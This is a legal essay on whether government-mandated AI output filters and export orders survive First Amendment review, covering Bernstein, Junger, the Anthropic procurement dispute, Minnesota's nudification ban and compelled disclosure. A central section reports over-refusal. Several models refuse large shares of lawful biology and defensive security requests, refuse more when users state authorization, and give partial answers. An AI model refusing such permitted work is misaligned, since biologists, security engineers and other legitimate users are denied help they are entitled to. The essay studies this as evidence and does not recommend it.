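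The judges in *Bernstein* reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The rule set no firm deadline for the final decision and did not let applicants seek review in court, so it failed under *Freedman*. But the court withdrew the opinion later that year to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules and the larger panel never ruled, so *Bernstein* is now useful only for its reasoning.

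*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still a precedent in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his computer law course. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes a computer do something, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which national security could outweigh the burden on speech. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider new export rules, without holding that the export licence requirement was a prior restraint.

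Both cases concerned text that a person had written for other people to read. An export order against an AI model could instead restrict the model's weights or access to its output, and the legal position differs for each.

| What the order controls | Who can read it? | Do the export rules fit? | First Amendment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programmers | Yes, the rules name it | Good, but under intermediate scrutiny in *Junger* |
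| Weights | Nobody, in any ordinary sense | Probably, as the technology itself | Weak for the weights alone |
| Access to outputs | Every user | Doubtful | Strongest for users, if outputs are speech |

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights most clearly. Weights also have the weakest claim to be speech. In that respect they resemble object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and the export rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But when a company runs a model on its own servers, the weights stay there, so a control on weights alone would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers. To stop customers from using the model, Commerce had to restrict access to it. Commerce has the least statutory authority over access, which is also where users have the strongest interest in reading the output.

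Rozenshtein suggests a way around the statutory problem. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might itself be an export. This would strengthen Commerce's claim to authority over particular answers but weaken its position under the First Amendment, because officials would be licensing text based on its content.

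If outputs are speech, the June directive had the faults the judges found in *Bernstein*, and some were worse. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The directive applied to one company and relied on no published standard for a safe model. Commerce never went to court, though its controls lasted longer than the 14-day limit in *Thirty-Seven Photographs*.

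The government has two good replies. An order limited to a model's ability to break into computers on its own would restrict conduct rather than speech. And in a 2020 case about foreign aid groups, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But the directive also covered foreign nationals in the United States, who have those rights, and in practice it cut off every American user. Under the reasoning in *Pappert*, the order restricted Americans too, because Anthropic could obey it only by shutting them out.

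### The government as customer

Officials have more freedom when they buy AI than when they regulate it. An agency may choose a model that avoids political opinions, or one that answers any lawful military question, because it is selecting a tool for its own work. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer that disliked those standards could decline to sell to the government.

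*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. Congress had offered funding to groups fighting HIV on the condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the government could decide what its own programme funded, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside it. By analogy, an agency may specify how the version of a model it buys should answer, but may not demand that the developer give the public the same answers.

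The Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and publicly explained why. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a risk to the military supply chain and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

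On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier. Courts give the government some leeway when it ends a contract over a contractor's speech, weighing its needs as a customer against the right to speak. But she held that this leeway did not apply to a boycott reaching private business, which was an exercise of sovereign power, and that the government would have lost even if it had applied. Citing *Vullo*, she rejected the argument that the dispute involved only business dealings and no speech.

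Lin protected what Anthropic and its chief executive had said about AI policy, not anything Claude wrote. A developer can therefore bring a retaliation claim without proving that a model's output is speech. Anthropic might have made such a claim against the June export order, since Hegseth publicly celebrated it as vindicating the earlier ban. But Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce acted because of the company's criticism rather than the reported weakness in Fable.

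Officials may be able to get much of what they want through ordinary purchasing conditions, without punishing anyone. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts whom thezvi quotes, points out that the government can require testing and security reviews as a condition of federal contracts. It could lawfully insist on reviewing the models it buys. If it refused to buy anything from a company until the company changed what its public chatbot would say, the 2013 decision would give the company strong grounds to sue.

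## How much lawful speech do filters block?

The best filters block well under 1% of ordinary chatbot traffic, but some models have refused a third or more of lawful requests from biologists and security engineers. These rates would matter in court because a rule that blocks a great deal of lawful speech is hard to defend as narrowly tailored. In *Pappert*, the court struck down Pennsylvania's website-blocking law partly because it blocked lawful sites.

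Developers' published error rates can understate how much lawful speech their filters block, because developers measure errors against their own rules rather than the law. For a court, a false positive is a lawful output that the filter blocks. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a false positive is a block on content outside the range the company meant to cover, and that range includes much of virology and toxicology. Blocking a pharmacologist's question about how a toxin binds to a cell could therefore count as correct even if the question is lawful.

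### Why most blocked outputs are lawful

Suppose a chatbot produces a billion outputs, of which 10,000 are unlawful, and its filter blocks 99% of the unlawful outputs and 0.1% of the lawful ones. The filter would block 9,900 unlawful outputs and about a million lawful ones. Even with this low error rate, about 99% of the blocked outputs would be lawful, because lawful outputs are so much more common.

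A second check can reduce the number of lawful outputs blocked. Suppose a slower, more accurate program reviews everything the first one flags, clears 99% of the lawful outputs, and confirms 99% of the unlawful ones. The system then blocks about 10,000 lawful outputs and 9,801 unlawful ones, but it misses 199 unlawful outputs instead of 100. A real second check may help less, since different programs often misclassify the same texts.

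Narrowing the topic can help even more. Suppose the law covers only chemical weapons, and all 10,000 unlawful outputs are among a million outputs about chemistry. A filter that checks only those million outputs, with the original error rates, wrongly blocks only 990. But lawful and unlawful answers about chemistry look alike, so the filter may make far more mistakes on chemistry than on other subjects. If it wrongly blocks 26% of the lawful chemistry outputs, as one real system did on hard exam questions, most of the advantage disappears.

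| Filter | Unlawful outputs blocked | Lawful outputs blocked | Lawful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, all subjects | 9,900 | About 1,000,000 | 99% |
| With a second check | 9,801 | About 10,000 | 51% |
| Chemistry only, 0.1% error | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |
| Chemistry only, 26% error | 9,900 | About 257,000 | 96% |

The results also depend on how common unlawful outputs are. If a million of the billion outputs were unlawful, about half of the outputs the original filter blocked would be unlawful. A filter for category (b) of the sample statute, nonconsensual sexual images, might therefore do much better on an app built to undress photographs than on a general chatbot.

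### Ordinary users

Researchers first measured false refusals by collecting harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) contained 250 such prompts, all written by hand. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), its results suggested that models were reacting to alarming words instead of to what the user wanted. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench's comparison of 32 models found that safer models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

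Those tests are now too easy to reveal much. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models thousands of prompts from public test sets and found little room left for improvement on the classic false-refusal sets.

Real traffic is better evidence of what ordinary users lose. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's filter for weapons-related content on 5,000 conversations sampled from real traffic. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a redesigned system. That system has two stages, which work much like the two checks in the invented example. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

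A filter that blocked even 0.05% of a popular service's outputs would block 500,000 of the hypothetical billion. If only 10,000 of the billion were unlawful, at least 98% of those blocks would be mistakes.

Refusal training has also improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a test with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the company's consumer app. But the company ran this test without the classifiers it uses on the live service, so the result is weak evidence of how often users are blocked.

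The classifiers can block far more. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, it said that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks. It is also not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests and the Fable safeguards cover more subjects.

### Biologists and security engineers

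A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. Sharma and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to defeat, which suggests that the problem is partly due to the cost of running larger classifiers.

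Weidener and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of models, testing 19 in May 2026. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks and gave each task three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. One task asked for a molecule that binds to EGFR, a human protein, and then for one that binds to a bacterial toxin. They gave each model every prompt five times and used three other AI models to judge whether it had refused.

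| Model | Refused: ordinary human protein | Refused: most tightly controlled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Some of the refusals in the last column are wrong, because those prompts also described legitimate research. For example, designing a molecule that binds to a toxin can be a step towards an antidote. Weidener and colleagues wrote a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests to see whether models would refuse them. Grok 4.20 and both Claude models in the table refused all 15 every time, although Opus 4.7 refused harmless tasks about 25 times as often as Grok did.

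A challenger to a filter mandate could use that comparison to argue that much of the overblocking is unnecessary. The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 also supports this argument, because refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled while refusals of the most sensitive tasks were already at 100%. The government could reply that 15 blunt requests are a weak test of safety and that a cautious filter also protects against users who disguise what they want.

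Other biology studies from 2026 also found that error rates vary widely, but some suggest that strict safeguards need not cause many mistakes. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested models on screening biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. It concluded that developers can increase refusals in high-risk areas without refusing more questions about biology in general. But *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found significant refusal rates for routine research tasks, because models reacted more to the wording of a request than to the biology involved.

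Security engineers have a similar problem because defending a network requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Borges, Price and Levinson, 2026) tested how models respond to requests for authorised defensive work. Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused more often when users explained that they had permission. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reports the same effect in small models when the prompt invoked legal authority. A statute that exempted authorised users might therefore do little to help them unless the developer checked their status outside the conversation.

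In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) blame part of the problem on broad topic bans. They propose weighing how much an answer would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A developer can apply such a sliding scale, but a legislature would find it hard to write into a list of forbidden subjects like the one in the sample statute.

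Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which shows how far a developer may go when it is worried about a subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of a broader set of tasks, mostly science questions, went to an older model instead of Fable.

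In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A few more weeks of work could therefore have prevented most of the June blocks. The company argues that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked after the update. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November model, still warns that many biology and cybersecurity queries will go to less capable models.

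### Political slant

A filter that made more mistakes about one side's opinions than the other's would face a separate First Amendment objection, because government may not favour a viewpoint. The risk is greatest for category (c), "harmful misinformation". Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Pan and Xu, who found that models from Chinese developers refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese substantially more often than other models did. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so the gap may partly reflect compelled filtering, though differences in training data could also contribute.

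That finding does not show whether American models favour either party. Many bias tests could miss such a slant because they score only the answers a model gives. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) gives an example from prompts about nationality. All 63 confirmed refusals in one set came from a single model, Llama 3.1, and a test that discarded refusals would have hidden that difference. A model could likewise give balanced answers about abortion while refusing one side's requests for help with a speech.

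### When the law requires the filter

All these rates come from filters whose thresholds developers set for their own purposes. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. A company that does this voluntarily has to consider the customers it will annoy, and Weidener and colleagues note that developers now compete to advertise low false-refusal rates. Penalties under a government mandate could outweigh those commercial reasons to limit blocking.

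Suppose the developer in the invented example, fearing penalties, lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 99.9% of unlawful outputs but wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones. The filter would then stop 90 more unlawful outputs and block about nine million more lawful ones, or about 100,000 for each additional unlawful output stopped. The developer might think this worthwhile if missing a single unlawful output could cost it millions of dollars. A laboratory test of the filter at its original threshold would not predict how much lawful speech it blocks at the new one.

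In one real case, the June export order, Anthropic added a classifier under official pressure, and it flagged more harmless coding requests. But the company had chosen its wide safety margin before the officials acted, and by September it reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch. Pressure on one company for 18 days is also a poor guide to the effects of a permanent statute, under which a developer might never risk loosening its filter.

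A mandate would also apply to developers with less skill and money than Anthropic, whose 0.05% rate took years of work and a large research staff. Some might buy crude filters that block whole subjects.

Each block might also restrict the user more than it does now. On most of Anthropic's services, a user whose request is flagged still gets an answer from a weaker model, and biologists and security teams can apply for looser safeguards. Clause 2 of the sample statute would require the developer to block covered content from the weaker model too, no matter who asked.

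Refusal rates also don't count answers that are worse but not refused. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, 15.8% of all replies addressed the task but left out substantial parts of it. Under clause 1, a developer could train its model to give more of these partial replies, and the official refusal rate might even fall while users learned less.

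## What must a mandate prove if it is not a prior restraint?

A filter mandate that is not a prior restraint can still violate the First Amendment. If the law names the content that a model must not produce, as the sample statute does, it is content-based and usually subject to strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A narrow rule against weapons help or a carefully written rule against fake sexual images of real people could meet that test, but a ban on "harmful misinformation" almost certainly could not. Courts sometimes apply a milder test to laws that protect children, serve a security aim unrelated to content, or regulate professional conduct, but few filter mandates qualify.

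### Rules that name a subject

*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) concerned an Arizona town's limits on outdoor signs. A sign conveying an idea could cover 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely, while a sign directing people to an event could cover only six and had to come down within an hour of the event's end. A church sued after the town cited it for leaving its signs up too long. The Supreme Court held that the code was content-based because the limits depended on what each sign said, and that the town's innocent motive made no difference. A legislature that mandated AI filters out of a sincere wish to prevent poisonings would face the same objection.

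*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how much evidence strict scrutiny can require. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on studies that linked the games to aggression. The Court required proof that there was an actual problem and that restricting speech was necessary to solve it, but the studies showed at most a weak correlation. One of the state's own experts had found similar effects from cartoons, which California did not restrict. A government defending a filter would likewise have to show that a model's answers lead to harm, and explain why the law does not cover textbooks and search engines that supply the same information.

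The government could avoid this burden if the filters blocked only unprotected speech, but it cannot create a new unprotected category for dangerous AI output. In *Chiles*, Colorado pointed to several traditions of regulating medicine, including licensing and malpractice suits, and asked the U.S. Supreme Court to recognise a broader power over substandard care. The Court refused to combine those traditions into such a power.

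### Help with weapons

The easiest defence of category (a), practical help in making biological or chemical weapons, would be that the blocked answers are part of a crime, but the exception for speech integral to crime is narrow. The U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Chiles* that the speech must have a close causal connection to a separate unlawful act, as an offer to sell contraband does. If a user tells a chatbot that he wants to poison a crowd and asks how, a full answer would probably qualify. But category (a) also covers the same answer given to a toxicology student, which contributes to no crime.

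*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best precedent for treating instructions as criminal assistance. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed many of its instructions murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. A federal appeals court let the victims' relatives sue. But Paladin had conceded that it intended the book to help criminals, in order to get an early ruling on the First Amendment. The court cautioned that a publisher who merely foresees misuse might have a constitutional defence. A developer that trains its model to refuse weapons requests does not intend to help criminals, so *Rice* would not cover most answers a mandate would block.

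The Lawfare essay is therefore right about only some weapons instructions when it says they are almost certainly outside the First Amendment. To restrict the others, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on teaching law and peaceful negotiation to terrorist groups. The Court reasoned that such teaching could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. It did not require proof that a particular lesson would lead to an attack, and it gave weight to the predictions of Congress and the executive about national security.

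That is a much lighter burden of proof than California faced in *Brown*, and it would help Congress defend a weapons filter. A state legislature, which has no responsibility for foreign affairs, could expect less deference. The restriction in *Holder* was also narrower. The plaintiffs wanted to work directly with groups they knew the government had designated as terrorist, and the law left them free to speak independently about those groups, even in support of them. Most chatbot users have no known connection to terrorism.

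A challenger would also point to a less restrictive law. Since 1999, it has been a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime, or knowing that the student plans to use it in one. The law does not apply to people who teach without that intent or knowledge. But a developer usually cannot tell what a user intends, and a prosecution after an attack comes too late for the victims. A court could reasonably find that a filter prevents harm that the criminal law does not.

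The filter would still have to allow textbook science, and the term "practical help" does not define the boundary between the two. The statute in *Holder* is a partial guide because it covered training in a specific skill and advice based on specialised knowledge, but not general knowledge. Under that approach, an AI model could explain how nerve agents stop an enzyme that muscles need, but could not provide a tested production method or diagnose a failed batch.

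The hardest cases involve technical details that anyone can find in a university library. Blocking them hinders students and may add little safety. The government's best reply is that a chatbot can assemble scattered details, answer follow-up questions and correct a novice's mistakes, which a library book cannot do. The government would need evidence of this, such as a trial in which novices using the model got further on a harmless substitute task than novices using only the internet. It would also need to show that the filter was no broader than necessary. Anthropic's August rewrite of its biology classifier, which removed most of the earlier blocks, would help a challenger prove that a narrower filter was possible.

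### Sexual images of real people

Category (b) includes some unprotected material, namely obscene images and sexual images of actual children. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) limits how far a legislature can extend that exclusion to invented images. Congress had banned computer-generated pictures that appeared to show minors in sexual situations, even if no child was involved in making them. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, sued and won. The Court reasoned that child pornography is unprotected because making it abuses children, and a wholly invented picture has no such victim. The government argued that these pictures might encourage abusers, but the Court found the connection too indirect.

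The Court distinguished pictures made by altering innocent photographs of real children, because those affect the interests of the children shown. Category (b) covers only real people, so every case has an identifiable victim. For adults, the closest precedent is *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The law punished only people who intentionally shared an image and knew, or should have known, that the person in it had not agreed.

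#### Minnesota's nudification ban

In 2026 Minnesota went further, with a law that amounts to a filter mandate for one kind of image. *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars whoever controls an app or website from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means producing a realistic image of an identifiable person with an intimate part that the original did not show. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500,000, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages. The ban does not apply to programs that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

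xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates and edits pictures, sued on 27 July, days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he thought that a company facing real harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes. He also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

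The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts usually consider the challenger's chances before granting such an order, so this one is a mildly bad sign for Minnesota, but it is not a ruling on the First Amendment. As far as is known, the appeal was still undecided in early December.

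Minnesota's main argument is that strict scrutiny does not apply. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes Grok Imagine as a tool and the ban as a rule about one of its functions. The state points out that someone may lawfully make the same picture by hand in Photoshop, so the law must be aimed at technology instead of content. This is unconvincing because whether an edit is legal depends on what the new picture shows, for example a breast or a hat. The law in *Playboy* also covered only one technology, cable television, and the Supreme Court still treated it as content-based.

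The state has a better argument under strict scrutiny. xAI accepts that protecting people from these images is an important aim and disputes only the means. It proposes relying on existing laws, such as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which punishes people who publish nonconsensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them on request. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that those laws work only after someone has found the image, and that more than half of victims do not know who made it. As further evidence against relying on those laws, it cites xAI's own statement that the company made over 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children in 2026, while the laws were in force.

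The law's weaknesses are in its drafting. The ban has no exception for consent, so an adult may not use the technology on a photograph of herself. Minnesota answers that she can take a real nude photograph, but a state cannot usually justify a ban on protected speech by pointing to another way of producing it. Minnesota also reads the law to cover a realistic edit that puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo. The state says the realism requirement excludes parody, but the law would still cover some political satire, such as a convincing picture of a senator in swimming trunks.

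xAI also objects that a company is liable whether or not it knew about an image or intended it, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company can be liable. Minnesota replies that xAI knows how often people misuse its tool. But knowing that some users will succeed is different from knowing about a particular image, and in *Smith v. California* the Court would not let a city convict a bookseller who did not know what was in a book. With penalties this high, a cautious company would probably block swimwear, medical images and much else.

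The sample statute avoids some of these problems. Category (b) requires both a sexual image and a lack of consent. A developer obeys clause 2 by running the classifier, so it would not owe a penalty under that clause just because one image got through. But a classifier cannot determine consent from an image, so to avoid blocking lawful images, a developer would need some way for the person in the photograph to confirm consent.

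### False statements

Category (c) fails because the government may not ban a statement merely for being false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board falsely claimed at a meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. A federal law made that lie a crime, and the Supreme Court struck it down 6–3. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, explained that laws against fraud and perjury punish lies that cause a further legal harm. He added that the government could have answered this lie by publishing a database of medal winners.

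Two other justices applied intermediate scrutiny, because the law covered facts that anyone could check. They warned that laws against false claims about history, religion or the social sciences would be much more dangerous. A filter for "harmful misinformation" would cover those subjects, so it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

California tried a narrower law on deceptive election content, including content made with AI. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, U.S. District Judge John Mendez held that the law discriminated by content and had to pass strict scrutiny. California had real evidence of a problem, including robocalls that imitated President Biden and discouraged people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary, according to AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*. Mendez accepted that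 the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but struck the law down because it was not the least restrictive means of protecting them. In an earlier ruling in the case, he had pointed to defamation suits and replies by other speakers as alternatives.

In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit declined to block Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). That decision did not establish that the law is valid, and the challenge continues. Rozenshtein told Fortune that he was almost certain the courts would strike it down, since the First Amendment has no exception for false political speech.

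A filter mandate could still cover some falsehoods. The Supreme Court wrote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Unlike a rule against misleading claims about a candidate's record, a rule against giving users the wrong election date has a checkable standard and addresses a specific harm.

### When courts apply a milder test

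#### Protecting children

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that adults can still see it after proving their age, so the law burdens adults' speech only incidentally. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its content.

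A law requiring an age check before a chatbot writes explicit sexual scenes would fit this reasoning well. The sample statute would not, because clauses 1 and 2 block the content for adults too. The ruling also depended on the material being sexual. In *Brown*, the Court refused to let California treat violent games like pornography for minors. A state would have the same trouble treating political falsehoods or discussion of self-harm that way.

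#### Security aims unrelated to content

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, an aim unrelated to what those users said. The government also feared that China would secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court did not need to decide whether that second aim was content-based, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone.

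That reasoning suggests a test for AI laws with mixed aims, which is whether the legislature can defend the law without mentioning what anyone reads. It can do so for a requirement that developers protect model weights from theft or stop agents from breaking into computers, but not for a filter on answers about weapons, because the danger of those answers lies in what readers learn.

#### Professional advice

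A state might argue that a chatbot giving medical or psychological advice is practising a profession. *Chiles* largely rules out that argument. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Colorado's restriction on talk therapy discriminated by viewpoint, because it still let counsellors support a young client's gender transition. It also held that a counsellor's licence did not reduce the protection for her speech. The Court returned the case to the lower courts to apply the stricter test, and strongly hinted that the law would fail, according to SCOTUSblog.

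The Court left two exceptions. A state may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and it may regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, as when a doctor must explain the risks of an operation. A ban on all psychological advice from chatbots fits neither, though it would not favour one view. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, wrote separately to defend the distinction between viewpoint-based and other content-based laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* reports. Under *Reed*, both kinds normally face strict scrutiny.

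The Court treated malpractice suits more favourably because a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. That requirement protects harmless speech that a regulator dislikes. By analogy, a state has a better chance of defending clause 4 of the sample statute, which requires proof of harm, than a filter that blocks bad advice before anyone has relied on it.

### California's self-harm protocols

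California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Courts would probably apply different tests to different duties in the law.

| Duty in SB 243 | Users covered | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human | Anyone who might reasonably be misled | Lenient, as a factual disclosure |
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | All users | Probably lenient |
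| Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | All users | Strict, if it requires blocking |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images | Users known to be minors | Probably intermediate |

The crisis referral adds a telephone number to a conversation without blocking any output. An operator could object that the number interrupts a story or a philosophical discussion, but it is uncontroversial factual information about where to get help. A requirement to add this kind of warning is much easier to defend than a requirement to withhold speech.

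The protocol is a harder case because an operator may not offer the chatbot without one. SB 243 names the content the protocol must prevent, and its wording could cover a novelist's scene, a conversation about a relative's death, or an argument for legalising assisted dying. Protecting minors cannot justify the rule, since it applies to adults and the content is not sexual. But California lets each operator write its own protocol, and lists the referral as one way to prevent the content. The law restricts little speech if the state's courts accept a protocol based mainly on referrals, but it would probably fail strict scrutiny if they require operators to block every mention of suicide.

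*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) suggests a workable limit. A Minnesota man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to hang themselves. The state's supreme court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consisted of words. The court required a direct connection between the speech and a particular person's suicide. A protocol to stop an AI from giving suicide methods to a user who has expressed suicidal thoughts would come close to meeting that requirement, but a ban on sympathetic discussion of suicide would not.

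### Challenging all of a law or part of it

A developer can ask a court to block a law entirely (a facial challenge) or only for particular speech (an as-applied challenge). To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, the developer must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones.

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court made facial challenges harder to win by requiring courts to work out everything a law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and weigh those against the rest. It sent back the Florida and Texas cases because the lower courts had considered the laws mainly as rules for the largest platforms' feeds, without asking how they affected services such as direct messages.

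The Minnesota Attorney General's Office relies heavily on *Moody* against xAI. It argues that many of the images the state's law covers are unprotected, and that xAI offers only a few examples of lawful ones, such as politicians in a reflecting pool or a boxing ring, with no figures on how common they are. The Supreme Court has not explained how to weigh a large number of unlawful images against a few important kinds of lawful one. A developer planning a facial challenge would therefore benefit from presenting measurements of what its filter blocks. Access to its own logs makes these easier for a developer to obtain than for a user.

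The requirement protects categories (a) and (b) more than category (c). Judge Mendez blocked most of California's election law in October 2024, three months after *Moody*, because he found that its unconstitutional applications far outweighed its legitimate ones. A judge could block the "harmful misinformation" category for the same reason and leave the weapons category in force.

Minnesota also argues that xAI cannot bring an as-applied challenge because the state has not yet applied the law to it. *Chiles* weakens that argument. Kaley Chiles sued before Colorado had punished her, and challenged the law only as it applied to talk therapy. The Court let her proceed because she faced a credible threat of enforcement. A developer could concede that the state may require filters to block instructions for making nerve agents, and ask a court to protect only its model's answers to toxicology students.

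## Which safety mandates could survive?

Mandates that control what a model does or require its developer to report facts are the most likely to survive First Amendment review, while those that let officials decide what users may read are the least likely. The main AI safety laws in California and New York center on publishing and reporting, which puts them in the first group. But disclosure laws carry their own constitutional risk because they compel companies to speak. They would do so even if a court held that model outputs are not speech, because a company's staff write its reports.

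### When the state may compel disclosure

A law that requires a speaker to say something normally faces strict scrutiny. The main exceptions concern commercial speech, which covers advertising and, in some courts, other information about a product. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the same disclosure rule can have very different odds of being upheld depending on which test the judge applies.

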